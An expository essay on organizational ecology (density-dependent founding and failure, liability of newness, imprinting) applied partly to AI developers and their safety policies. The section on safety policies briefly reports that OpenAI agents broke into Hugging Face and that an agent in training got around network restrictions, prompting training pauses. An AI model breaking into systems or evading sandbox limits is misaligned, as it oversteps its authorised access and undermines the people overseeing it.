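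The results for American shops were quite different. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (2006), by the same economists, found that new shops replacing much less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth in output per worker. Large national chains opened many of the most productive new shops, while many of the shops that closed belonged to firms with a single outlet. The shop-level figures count a new branch of an old chain as entry, but a sociologist tracking companies would count it as growth of an existing firm. Company-level figures would therefore show some small retailers closing, the chains growing a lot, and far less entry than the shop-level figures suggest.

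Pollution is a closer comparison for safety than productivity is, because customers rarely pay for cleaner production. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, found that air pollution from US factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 even though output grew substantially. Most of the fall came from lower emissions per unit of the same products, and little came from a shift towards cleaner products. Using an economic model, they attributed most of the fall to environmental regulation rather than to trade or rising productivity. They estimated that regulation had the effect of a pollution tax that doubled over the period.

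Emissions per tonne of steel can fall because a steelworks fits a filter, because a clean steelworks takes orders from a dirty one, or because the dirty one closes, so the pollution result does not prove that existing factories cleaned up. Suppose that a clean plant emits 1 kg a tonne, a dirty plant emits 9 kg, and each makes half of the steel, so the average is 5 kg. The average falls to 2 kg if the dirty plant cuts its emissions to 3 kg, but also if it closes and a new plant emitting 3 kg replaces it. Distinguishing these cases requires records that follow individual plants through entry and exit, not just a split by product. Shapiro and Walker's result by itself is therefore better evidence that regulation worked than that it worked by making existing plants adapt.

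### Why the balance differs

The share of an industry's improvement attributed to replacement depends heavily on the length of the period studied. Over one year, few firms enter or leave and new ones are usually small, so nearly all measured change comes from continuing firms. Over twenty years, the same industry will seem to depend much more on replacement. A firm that opened in the second year and improved for the next eighteen counts entirely as an entrant, even though most of its gain came from adaptation.

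Replacement should also play a larger role when an improvement requires changes to core features than when firms can add it to what they already do. A factory can often fit pollution equipment without changing what it makes or who buys it, so inertia theory gives little reason to expect that it would have to close. A small shop would find it much harder to become a warehouse store with computerised stock control, because it might need a different building, location and customers. Opening a new shop is probably cheaper. This explanation fits the factories and shops above, but two industries are too few to test it.

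Regulation can push an industry toward either adaptation or replacement. A regulator that requires every existing plant to meet a pollution standard by a certain date encourages adaptation, whereas one that applies the standard only to new plants may keep old, dirty ones open for longer. Rules on entry and growth also matter. When American states let banks open more branches, better-run banks took business from weaker ones.

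### Safety policies inside AI developers

Because few sizable AI developers have closed, most of the visible changes in their approach to safety have happened inside existing firms. In 2026 some of these changes strengthened that approach and others weakened it, sometimes within the same firm.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have before building more capable models, with effect from 24 February. The new version replaced a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Six months later, however, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside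 tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI became more cautious after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved a release planned for October. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption did not keep it from the frontier for long.

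Of these changes, Anthropic's has the strongest claim to have touched a core feature. Hannan and Freeman counted stated goals as core because an organization uses them to win legitimacy and resources. Anthropic had presented itself to staff, investors and governments as a company that would put safety first, and its promise to stop under certain conditions was part of that. Yet dropping the promise changed neither the company's technology nor its customers. If the pledge was core, inertia theory predicts a higher risk of failure, but by November Anthropic's models led the Artificial Analysis index. Nine months is too short to test a prediction about mortality, but it does show that any penalty was not immediate. A possible reason is that businesses buying AI models care mostly about how good the models are, and that the people most upset by the change were not customers.

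The condition about competitors looks like Hannan and Freeman's problem of collective rationality. A pause may make sense if every leading developer pauses, but harm a developer that pauses alone. If so, the rewrite was more a response to rivals' position than a change of values, and Anthropic might restore the pledge if the others made one too. But a company can also use competition as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

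OpenAI's pauses look peripheral. They stopped certain activities for a time and left the company's goals, customers and technology much as before. The rewrite of its safety rules could go deeper, depending on who gains the power to stop a training run. A longer checklist for engineers would leave the core intact, but letting a safety team or an outside evaluator halt a run over executives' objections would change the forms of authority, and the company may find that harder to do and to reverse. A new incident prompted the September pause, OpenAI's second within about two months. Kelly and Amburgey's momentum would also predict a second pause, since a company that has paused once knows how to do it again, but the incident is a simpler explanation.

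In the decomposition, all of these changes count as within-firm. If a developer with half the market lowers its safety score by 0.1 in February and raises it by 0.1 in August, the industry average falls by 0.05 and then recovers. There is no agreed safety score for AI developers, and published policies are a poor substitute because a company can ignore a strict policy, or weaken the text without changing what its engineers do. The 2026 changes still show that leading developers can rewrite their safety rules within months, much faster than new firms could replace those developers. They also show that a developer can easily undo such a change.

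## How does the number of firms affect entry and failure?

New firms can replace old ones only as fast as firms enter and leave. The ecologists' main model ties the rates of entry and failure to density, the number of organizations in the population. Each extra firm makes entry easier and failure rarer when the population is small, but makes entry harder and failure more common when it is large. By 1996 the model was so well established that, according to Carroll, at least one journal editor had stopped publishing basic tests of it.

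### Legitimation and competition

The founders of a new kind of organization have to explain it to everyone they deal with. In Carroll's example of car making in the late nineteenth century, investors were wary, suppliers and customers needed educating, and suitable staff were hard to find. Each new producer made things easier for the next, because more people had already come across the idea. Ecologists call this process legitimation, and it ends when people take the new kind of organization for granted. The tenth firm adds much more to it than the three-hundredth, so legitimation rises with density (the number of firms) at a falling rate.

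Diffuse competition is rivalry between organizations that depend on the same limited resources, whether or not they notice each other. Two labour unions may cooperate and belong to the same federation, but a worker who joins one is no longer available to the other. Ecologists argue that this kind of competition rises with density at an increasing rate, because each new firm adds more pairs of potential rivals than the one before. An eleventh firm adds 10 pairs, while a 101st adds 100.

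Legitimation has the larger effect when a population has few firms, and competition has the larger effect when it has many. As the population grows, its founding rate should therefore rise and then fall, while its mortality rate should fall and then rise.

The simplest formula for the founding rate is

r(N) = r₀ exp(aN − bN²)

Here N is density, r₀ is the base rate when there are almost no firms, a is the strength of legitimation and b is the strength of competition. The rate peaks at N = a/(2b), where the slope of the exponent, a − 2bN, is zero. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.00005, the peak is at 200 firms.

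| Number of firms | Founding rate, as a multiple of the base rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 1.0 |

The formula for mortality is the same with the signs of *a* and *b* reversed. The curve has the right shape overall, but exp(*aN*) alone rises at an increasing rate, while in the theory legitimation rises at a decreasing rate. Reading *a* as a measure of legitimation is therefore risky.

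### American labour unions

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the founding half of the model on American national labour unions from 1836 to 1985. They assembled histories of 633 unions and counted 479 foundings, leaving out unions that began as mergers or breakaway factions. They knew only the year of more than half of the foundings, so they assigned each of these a random date within its year. A second set of random dates gave almost the same results.

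They made the founding rate proportional to N^α exp(βN²), where N is the number of unions, α is between 0 and 1, and β is negative. This version matches the theory better than exp(aN) does because N^α rises more slowly as N grows. They estimated α at 0.423 and β at −0.000021, both statistically significant. With these estimates, the founding rate peaks at about 100 unions, where it is a little over twice the rate at 10 unions. The number of unions reached its maximum of 211 in 1954, when density had reduced the founding rate to about two thirds of its peak.

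Hannan and Freeman tested whether the effect of density came from something else that changed over those 150 years. They controlled for immigration, wages, business failures, national income, patents and several other series, and none of them removed the effect. But many of these series start decades after 1836, so they are a weak check on the early years, when legitimation should matter most.

The founding rate also depended on the number of recent foundings. It was about 2.3 times as high after a year with 15 foundings as after a year with none, perhaps because organizers took other people's success as a sign that the time was right.

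The founding rate of industrial unions, which recruit all the production workers at a site, did not differ significantly between the period before the Wagner Act of 1935 and the years 1935 to 1954. Labour historians often credit the Act, which protected union organizing, with the spread of these unions. The whole record contains only 96 foundings of industrial unions, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

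Growth in one type of organization may also hold back another. On one estimate, 50 industrial unions reduced the founding rate of craft unions, which organize a single occupation, by more than two thirds. The effect disappeared when Hannan and Freeman allowed the rate to differ between historical periods. Industrial unions surged only once, in the 1930s, so it is unclear from the record whether they or something else about the period held back craft unions.

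### Tests of mortality

Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes (2004), in *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death*, compiled 71 tests of the model's mortality prediction and reported that only eight contradicted it with statistical significance. This result is less decisive than it sounds because another dozen tests in their table also failed to show the predicted U shape, though not significantly, and many tests reuse the same records. American labour unions, for example, appear five times.

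Defenders of the model usually blame the contrary results on records that start too late. A record that begins when a population is already crowded misses the years in which legitimation was growing. This is a reasonable explanation for a test on Californian airlines that covers only 1979 to 1984. It does not explain the result for German car makers, whose mortality significantly contradicted the model even though their record starts in 1885. American, British and French car makers fitted the model over the same years.

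Banks and life insurers are useful cases because governments regulate who may start them. A 1990 study by Jane Banaszak-Holl and co-authors, included in Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes's review, found the predicted mortality pattern among Manhattan banks from 1791 to 1980 and American life insurers from 1759 to 1937. A later study found it among Illinois banks. The review gives the direction and significance of these effects but not their size.

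Regulation also makes the founding curve harder to interpret. Officials may refuse new charters because they think there are already enough banks, and existing banks may lobby them to do so. Either way, founding would fall at high density even if plenty of customers remained. Kuilman (2005) studied foreign banks in Shanghai, which first open a representative office and later seek a branch licence. The chance that a bank took the second step depended on how many banks were already operating, and the direction of the effect changed as that number rose. This could reflect the banks' judgement of the market, the regulator's, or both.

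In a meta-analysis, *Better Together*, Lander and Heugens (2017) concluded that legal and political approval of a type of organisation strengthens the effect of the number of firms on founding and reduces failure. Regulators may therefore encourage entry by recognising a type of firm in law, even if they meant only to control it.

### Density delay

Firms that start in a crowded year may have a higher risk of death throughout their lives, an effect that Carroll and Hannan proposed in 1989 and called density delay. One reason is that money and skilled people are scarce in crowded years, so new firms struggle to develop good routines. Another is that the best positions in the market are already taken, so new firms have to settle for poorer ones, which are hard to leave later.

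Suppose a firm that starts among 50 rivals faces a 5% risk of closing each year, and each extra rival at founding multiplies that risk by 1.002. A firm that starts among 300 rivals then faces a risk of about 8.2% a year. The first firm has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and the second a 42% chance, even if both face the same conditions after the second one opens.

Crowding could also have the opposite effect, because if it quickly kills off the weakest newcomers, the survivors may be unusually tough. But the evidence mostly favours density delay. Of the 34 tests that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list, 32 point in that direction, including one on American banks. The two exceptions were American trade associations and Pennsylvania telephone companies. These tests also reuse records, but Carroll thought density delay might be the most robust part of the model.

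### The rise and fall of American car producers

The model's best-known failure is in predicting what happens after a population peaks. The number of American car producers rose to almost 350 around 1910, then fell to fewer than 50 by 1945 and stayed fairly low. The number of firms fell similarly in many other industries. Carroll reports that simulations of the basic model reproduce the growth up to the peak but not the decline that follows.

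In the invented population, the founding rate peaks at 200 firms. If the base rate is two foundings a year and 4% of firms close each year, the formula implies that the population grows to about 276 firms and stays there, with roughly 11 opening and 11 closing every year. If a war or a depression cut the number to 50, there would be almost five foundings a year against two closures, and the population would climb back towards 276. If mortality rose with density, the population would settle at a lower level but would not collapse.

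Density delay can produce a decline in the number of firms, because the many firms that start near the peak keep failing at a higher rate for years. But the effects researchers usually estimate are rarely strong enough to explain a fall as steep as the one in car making.

Ecologists have proposed other explanations for why the number of firms declines late in an industry's life. Hannan suggested that the number of firms matters less as a population ages, because firms build reputations and alliances and people no longer need many examples to accept this kind of organization. Estimates for car makers in five European countries supported his view. William Barnett argued that organizations become stronger competitors as they age but weaker ones as they grow large. His simulations, based on American brewers and telephone companies, produced a late decline. Other researchers attribute such shakeouts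 to changes in technology.

Carroll expected that evidence would decide between the ecologists' competing models. He also pointed out that the number of car producers had begun to rise again after 1970. Researchers often attribute such late revivals to small specialists. The density model is therefore more useful for the first decades of an industry than for predicting how many firms will eventually remain.

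### What does a count measure?

Lynne Zucker in 1989, and Joel Baum and Walter Powell in 1995, objected to using density, the number of organizations in a population, to measure legitimation. Ecologists see foundings rise with density and infer that people have come to take that form of organization for granted, without observing what people think. Critics have also argued that legitimation should include legal and political approval.

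Carroll replied that nobody can measure what people took for granted a century ago and compare it across countries, so inferring it from a model is sensible in the meantime. He agreed that legal approval matters a great deal. The Volstead Act, which banned the sale of alcohol in the US from 1920 to 1933, obviously affected brewers. But he thought such laws were too specific to their time and place for a general theory, and preferred to treat them as control variables. This is reasonable for testing the model, but it leaves out how a government's own laws would change the population, which is what the government would most like to know.

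The critics are right that several processes could produce the rising part of the curve. Hannan and Freeman described two others. Existing organizations may be the only places where people can learn to run one, so more organizations means more potential founders. People may also copy what seems to be working. Either process would make founding rise with density even if outsiders found the form no more natural than before.

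A count can also include firms that do not help establish a new form. Haveman and David discuss makers of disk arrays, a kind of computer storage. The number of these firms grew, but the disk-array maker did not become a recognised form. Most of the firms had come from other fields and kept their identities there. On this argument, only growth in the number of firms that mainly made disk arrays would have helped establish the form.

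In 1991, Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput raised the statistical objection that density may pick up the effect of unrecorded differences between firms. Suppose ten firms enter an industry every year, five with a 20% risk of closing each year and five with a 2% risk. The average risk is 11% in the first year. After twenty years the industry has about 108 firms, most of them low-risk because the high-risk firms close sooner, and the average risk is about 6%. Mortality has fallen as density has risen, without any effect from legitimation.

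This objection is strongest for the early fall in mortality. It can't easily explain the later rise, and it doesn't apply in the same way to foundings. Founding studies have a similar weakness, though, because an unrecorded economic change could attract new firms and raise density at the same time.

Economists such as Richard Nelson objected that counting firms gives large and small ones equal weight. Carroll answered that recent tests allow for size and still find effects of density. Competition also depends on how similar firms are. Manhattan hotels competed most intensely with hotels of similar size, price and location. Toronto day-care centres were more likely to fail when other centres took children of the same ages, and less likely when others took different ages. The basic model averages over such differences, so it may fit a whole population but be wrong about any particular pair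 of firms.

In *Organizational form emergence*, Bogaert, Boone and colleagues (2016) combined the results of many studies and found that density increases legitimation on average, though the effect varies widely between populations. The effect on founding tended to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries. They suggest that people accept a form more readily when its products are tangible and its goals look simple. The general pattern seems real, but it could easily be weak in a new industry.

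### The entry of AI developers after 2022

The founding dates of the main AI developers look at first like the rising part of the curve. Four of them, xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, started in 2023. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a company that wanted to spend heavily on training a language model had to explain to most investors and customers why the model would be useful. After the release, companies had to explain this much less.

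That is legitimation in the ordinary sense. In the density model, however, a type of organization gains acceptance as the number of such organizations grows, and there were still very few AI developers in 2022. The success of one product probably did more to change people's minds than the number of developers did.

Existing developers' training of staff may explain some of the entry just as well as legitimation does, since Anthropic's and Mistral's founders had all worked for existing developers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, fits this explanation less well. Studying founders who had never worked for a leading developer could help separate the two explanations. If it became much easier for them to raise money after 2022, that would suggest legitimation. If former employees of the leading developers received nearly all the money, the existing developers probably contributed more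 by training future founders.

Other findings suggest that density would have a fairly weak effect on AI developers, because AI models are not tangible products and several developers say they pursue a public mission as well as profit, so their goals are less simple than a car maker's. Google, Meta and Alibaba were already famous for other businesses. If the pattern found among disk-array makers holds here, their entry did less to establish the AI developer as a distinct kind of company than the entry of a new company such as Mistral did.

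Fitting the model would require a register of entries and exits, not just founding dates, and nobody appears to have published one. Hannan and Freeman got imprecise results even with 96 foundings of industrial unions, and it is doubtful that the model is meaningful for a population of about ten firms.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Hannan, Carroll and two co-authors suggested in 1995 that legitimation crosses borders more easily than competition does. Tariffs and distance impede the movement of products, factories and workers, but people in one country can read about cars in another. They studied the entry of car makers in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Italy from 1886 to 1981. In every country except Britain, entry fitted a model in which legitimation depended on the number of producers in all of Europe and competition on the number at home. Kuilman found something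 similar in banking, where developments in Hong Kong were very important in explaining how foreign banks re-emerged in Shanghai.

If this is right, a country that reduces its own number of firms may hardly affect how many people want to start new ones. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is −0.00002, which are round numbers close to the union estimates, and a new rule closes 40 of a country's 60 producers. If legitimation depended only on producers at home, the founding rate would fall by 31%. If another 240 producers abroad also counted towards it, the founding rate would stay almost the same, because legitimation would fall only slightly and weaker competition at home would offset the fall. The government would have to keep enforcing the rule against a steady supply of would-be entrants. A country with no producers could attract its first one without having to establish the form from scratch.

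The comparison with cars does not hold for competition. Car makers had to ship their products and often build factories abroad, whereas customers in most countries can use an AI model over the internet, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. If one country closed some of its developers, foreign developers could take over many of their customers without opening an office there. Domestic entry might then fall, but the number of developers worldwide would change much less. A rule on which models companies may sell in a country would apply to foreign firms too. Its effect would depend on how much those firms wanted that country's customers, and it would be hard to enforce against models that people can download and run themselves.

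## Are young firms more likely to fail?

In most populations studied, young firms fail more often than old ones. It is harder to show that youth is the cause, because young firms also tend to be small and short of money, and the failure rate of any group of firms will drop over time as the weak ones leave. Separating youth from lack of money matters for AI developers, because several of them are young but have far more money than most firms ever do.

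### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations are more likely to fail than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". Their members have to learn jobs that nobody there has done before and spend a lot of time working out who does what. They are often strangers who don't yet know whom to rely on. Customers usually have a supplier already, and Singh and Lumsden list failure to win them from established competitors among the key reasons new organizations fail.

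Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia also predicts that young organizations are more likely to fail, because Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to become more reliable with age. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan ran the first well-known tests in 1983, on American labour unions, newspaper publishers and semiconductor makers. The death rate fell with age in all three populations, although the pattern differed between closure and absorption by merger. Small and very large organizations each faced risks of their own, but age still had an effect after controlling for size.

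### Young or just small?

Comparing young and old firms without accounting for size can still be misleading. The table gives invented yearly risks of failure for an industry in which aging makes a firm more likely to fail.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 10% | 14% |
| Large firms | 2% | 4% |

If 90% of the young firms and 30% of the old ones are small, the average risk is 9.2% for young firms and 7.0% for old ones. Age appears to lower the risk, although it raises the risk for small and large firms alike.

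Barron, West and Hannan found in 1994 that older credit unions (savings and loan cooperatives) in New York were more likely to fail than younger ones, after allowing for size. This shows that the effect of age can go in either direction, but it does not overturn the 1983 tests, which also allowed for size.

Researchers who control for a firm's current size could exaggerate how much size protects it. A firm in trouble often loses customers and staff before it closes, so its small size may be a result of its decline. Using size at founding avoids this problem, but it is a poor guide to a firm that has since grown a hundredfold.

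Singh and Lumsden thought in 1990 that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness. They noted that the pattern could change when researchers accounted for other characteristics of each organization. They suggested that age may stand in for things that tend to come with it, such as skills and outside support.

### Four ways risk could change with age

Ecologists have proposed several other patterns. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020) still described the relation between age and failure in a firm's first years as an open question, and their list of hypotheses includes one in which age makes no difference at all. The four main patterns in which it does are:

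| Pattern | Why the risk changes | Risk of failure as the firm ages |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | Members learn their roles and outsiders come to trust the firm | Falls from the start |
| Adolescence | Starting money and goodwill protect the firm until they run out | Low at first, rises to a peak, then falls |
| Obsolescence | The firm keeps its original design while its surroundings change | Rises |
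| Senescence | Rules, internal politics and old commitments pile up | Rises |

Obsolescence and senescence produce similar curves of failure rate by age. A firm in a market that never changed would not become obsolete, but it could still become slow and prone to internal conflict. If obsolescence is the problem, a new firm with the same outdated design would do no better.

*Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, distinguished the age of a commune from the age of its design. A new commune built on a century-old plan, for example, is a young organization with an old design. The study found strong evidence that communes both matured and suffered from senescence as they aged, and weaker evidence that old designs became obsolete. Maturation and senescence can therefore act on the same organization, and the observed relationship between age and failure is their net effect.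 Communes depend on their members' devotion more than most businesses do, so the balance could easily differ in other kinds of organizations.

Mahmood (1997), in *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, tested the adolescence pattern on new business establishments and found that it fit fairly well in all the industries studied. The test modeled the failure rate with a log-logistic curve, which can fall throughout or rise and then fall. The curve cannot fall and then rise again, so the fit is little evidence about what happens to old firms.

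### The first months

The liability of newness and the liability of adolescence differ mainly in what they predict for the first year or so. *Determinanten der Überlebenschancen neugegründeter Kleinbetriebe* (Brüderl, Preisendörfer and Baumann, 1991) draws on interviews with 1,849 people who had registered a business in Munich and the surrounding region in 1985 or 1986. By early 1990, 34% had deregistered their business. The risk of closing rose to a peak after nine to twelve months, then fell steadily. Starting capital, the number of staff at founding, and the founder's education and work experience were among the strongest influences on survival. The founder's sex and nationality had no clear effect, and neither did having a partner.

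In 1990, Brüderl and Schüssler had found the same rise and fall in failure rates. The usual explanation is a "honeymoon", in which a new firm survives on its starting resources. Founders also need time to find out whether the business works, and few give up while they still have money and the answer is unclear.

Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, thought that business registers miss the period when ventures are most likely to end. They used a survey that screened nearly 32,000 American adults and then followed people who were trying to start a business, interviewing them from 2005 to 2011. They dated each of 1,030 ventures from the first step anyone took towards starting it. The risk of ending was highest at the start, at about 3.1% a month on their graph (their text gives a peak of 2.6%), and fell to 1.5% by the 40th month. The peak among the registered Munich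 firms was 1.8%. About half of the American ventures ended during the six years, and the true share is probably higher because the sample excluded anyone who gave up before the first interview.

The two results are compatible because Brüderl and colleagues left out people who registered a business but never did any, many of whom Yang and Aldrich would have counted as early failures. Attempts to start a firm seem to fail most often right away, while firms that start trading have some months of protection. Dropping a plan after three weeks is also a much smaller event than closing a company with staff and customers, and more than half of founders still have another full-time job when they start.

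The studies disagree more about money. Brüderl and colleagues found that starting capital mattered a great deal, whereas Yang and Aldrich found that only a few starting conditions reduced the risk and that what founders did later mattered more. On average, founders invested about $33,000 in the first year and $62,000 afterwards. But people put more money into ventures that are going well, so good prospects may explain some of the later investment. Yang and Aldrich controlled for whether a venture had revenue and whether it covered its costs, but this only partly solves the problem.

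### Survival by luck

Daniel Levinthal showed in 1991 that mortality can fall with age even if firms learn nothing. In his model, a firm's capital rises and falls at random, and the firm fails when its capital runs out. Older firms seem hardier because the unlucky ones have already failed.

Suppose 1,000 identical firms each start with six units of capital. Every quarter, each firm gains or loses one unit with equal probability, and it closes when it reaches zero. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory.

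| Year | Risk of closing, for a firm still open at the start of the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 2.1% |

No firm can close in the first year, because a firm that starts with six units still has two after four losses in a row. The risk of closing then rises to a peak and falls, as in the adolescence pattern. About 495 firms are still open after twenty years, and they hold 12 units on average, twice what they started with. A researcher who interviewed their managers would hear many explanations for this success, but they would all be wrong, because the success is due to chance.

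If the firms start with two units of money instead of six, 38% close in the first year and 21% of the rest close in the second, so the same process produces the newness pattern. Differences in starting money might therefore explain part of the disagreement over the first months.

Real firms do learn, and some are better than others from the beginning. Levinthal's account is most useful as a warning that a falling death rate alone does not show that old firms have become better at anything. Showing that they have learned would require other evidence, such as old firms doing better than young ones with the same amount of capital.

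### Failures among British AI firms

Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026), in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, recorded 4,392 British AI companies and universities from 2000 to 2024. New registrations fell from 396 in 2020 to 219 in 2024, while dissolutions rose from 27 to 101, or from 0.85% to 2.29% of all organizations recorded up to each year. The typical firm that dissolved had lasted four years.

The direction is believable, since many of these firms opened between 2015 and 2020 and have had time to run out of money. The level is probably too low, though. The record contains no dissolutions between 2000 and 2005, when 181 organizations registered, and only one between 2006 and 2010. It seems unlikely that so few British AI firms closed. Ashraf and colleagues started from a recent government-backed database and added firms by searching the web, which easily misses companies that closed long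 ago. After 40 months, the ventures that Yang and Aldrich followed still had about a 17% risk of failing each year.

The definition of dissolution can also overcount failures, because it includes firms in a voluntary arrangement, a deal with creditors that lets a company keep trading. The four-year figure doesn't mean that risk peaks at four years, because it covers only firms that have already dissolved, and many firms in the population are still young. Ashraf and colleagues forecast a dissolution ratio of 2.21% for 2030, but their range runs from below zero to 4.6%, so the forecast is of little use for planning.

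Most of these firms sell software or services and have little in common with a company that trains the largest models, so the study is better evidence about the customers and suppliers of frontier developers than about the developers themselves.

### Well-funded AI developers

Frontier developers are unusual because they can be both new and rich. Safe Superintelligence, which started in 2024, still had no public product in November 2026. Meta and SpaceX can pay for their models out of other businesses. Stinchcombe's reasons why young firms fail apply only partly to such firms. Their staff may be new to each other, but many have done the same work at another developer, and a famous parent company already has customers.

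How long a firm's capital protects it depends on how fast the firm spends it. A developer with no revenue that spent $10 billion a quarter on computing, about what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, would use up $30 billion in nine months. A small laboratory that trains few large models could operate on the same sum for many years. So developers with a rich parent company, large revenues of their own or low spending probably have the longest honeymoons.

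A long honeymoon weakens selection on how developers treat safety. Suppose that careless firms in the model lose some customers after incidents and so have a 45% chance of a good quarter, while careful firms have a 50% chance. With six units of starting capital, 81% of careful firms and 68% of careless ones are still open after five years, so selection has begun to shift the population towards careful firms. With 24 units, no firm can close within five years, and more than 99% of both kinds are still open after ten. The careless firms will still fail eventually, but they take 60 years on average, compared with 15 years when they start with six units.

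During that time, careless firms can also grow, hire and influence how others work. Customers may still switch to careful rivals, so selection can act through market share before any firm closes. But a developer with money to spare can cut its prices to win those customers back.

A tighter capital market, in which investors lend less or demand profits sooner, would shorten the honeymoon. More developers would fail or sell themselves to larger firms, and differences between developers would show up sooner. Developers would also have to raise money more often, so an accident would be more likely to happen just before one needed to persuade investors.

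Safer developers would not necessarily survive. The example assumed that carelessness costs money. If careful developers instead earn less because they release their models later, a tighter market would remove them faster than careless ones. A developer short of cash may also cut safety work first, since that work brings in little short-term revenue. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would have been much harder for a company that needed the income to pay its staff. A tighter market would affect Google and Meta least, whatever their safety records, because they can draw on their own profits.

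The effect of capital therefore depends on what investors consider. If they considered only growth, developers' conduct would depend largely on chance or on what cuts costs, whether capital was cheap or scarce. If they refused to fund developers with poor safety records, a developer could lose its funding long before it lost its customers. Funding rounds would then be a stronger test of conduct than the market for AI models, at least for developers without a wealthy parent company.

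## Do founding conditions shape a firm's later conduct?

Studies of banks, law firms and technology companies suggest that founding conditions affect how a firm is organized and what it is good at long after its starting money runs out, perhaps for decades. There is much less evidence that they determine how a firm behaves once its interests change.

### What imprinting means

In a widely used 2013 definition, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik describe imprinting as a process in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to outside influence. It keeps those features even after the surroundings have changed a lot.

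The idea that founding conditions shape later conduct goes back to the 1965 essay in which Stinchcombe proposed the liability of newness. He wanted to explain why organizations that started in the same period still looked alike long afterwards. Most American student fraternities, for example, began in one of three waves, and those of each wave kept traits from their own period. The first wave came in the 1840s, as northern colleges became more secular, and the second in the South in the late 1860s. In the third, between 1900 and 1920, Black, Catholic and Jewish students set up fraternities that opposed discrimination.

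Structural inertia is a broader idea than imprinting, because it also covers features that an organization acquired decades after its founding. Imprinting is about where a feature came from. An imprinted firm can still change its behaviour a great deal, for instance by using an old skill for a new purpose.

Selection can easily look like imprinting. Suppose that 100 firms open in the same year and half of them soon drop their founding model. If dropping it raises the yearly risk of closing from 5% to 15%, about 30 of the firms that kept the model are still open after ten years, but only 10 of those that dropped it. Three quarters of the survivors then have their original model, although only half of all the firms kept it. Anyone who studied only the survivors would overestimate how long founding features last.

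### Founders' plans for their staff

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford project on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how researchers visited firms that had at least ten employees and were, with a few exceptions, no more than ten years old. They asked a founder of each firm what organizational model he or she had started with, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They then sorted the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm chose them, and how it controlled their work, and found that five combinations stood out.

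| Model | What ties staff to the firm | How the firm chooses them | How it controls their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
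| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

Many of these models did not last long. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) report in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that about half of the 156 firms with full interviews had changed at least one of the three elements. Of the 49 that started with the engineering model, 25 still had it and 12 had become bureaucracies.

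However, a founder's original model predicted the size of the firm's administration at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not. This suggests that early choices about staffing shaped the firm even where its leaders later thought differently. The result also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, since the chief executives' answers should then have matched the present better.

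The same study found that failure became more likely after a change of model, but not after the hiring of an outside chief executive. This finding rests on only 28 failures, including sales in evident distress, among the 154 firms that the researchers followed until June 2001. Changing the model alone roughly tripled the risk of failure, but the standard errors imply a range from about 1.2 to 9 times the normal risk. For hiring an outside chief executive alone, the range runs from a sixth of the normal risk to almost five times it, so the study can't show that replacing the chief executive is safer. None of the 11 firms that started with the commitment model failed, but at the average failure rate all 11 would survive by luck about one time in nine.

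Changing the model could harm a firm by causing staff to leave. Baron, Hannan and Burton found that more employees left firms that had changed their model, and that the extra departures were mostly among the most senior staff. In their simplest estimate, yearly turnover was about 7% where the model stayed the same and 21% where all three elements had changed. (They put the gap at only 3.9 points because they squared the difference between two square roots instead of subtracting one square from the other.) Turnover rose most when firms moved to autocracy, or from the star model to bureaucracy, and it fell at the one firm that moved from bureaucracy to the engineering model.

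Baron and colleagues could not date the changes, so in some firms the departures may have come first. The 2006 study avoids this problem because it counted only failures after the interviews. Some hidden weakness may still have led firms both to change their model and to fail, though the researchers looked for one and did not find it.

### Banks and the rules of their first years

Young technology firms can show the effects of founding conditions over a decade at most. American banks allow a longer test, because states once had very different rules on bank branches. Some allowed branches throughout the state, some limited each bank to a single office, and others were in between. After 1978, deregulation began to let banks buy others across state lines.

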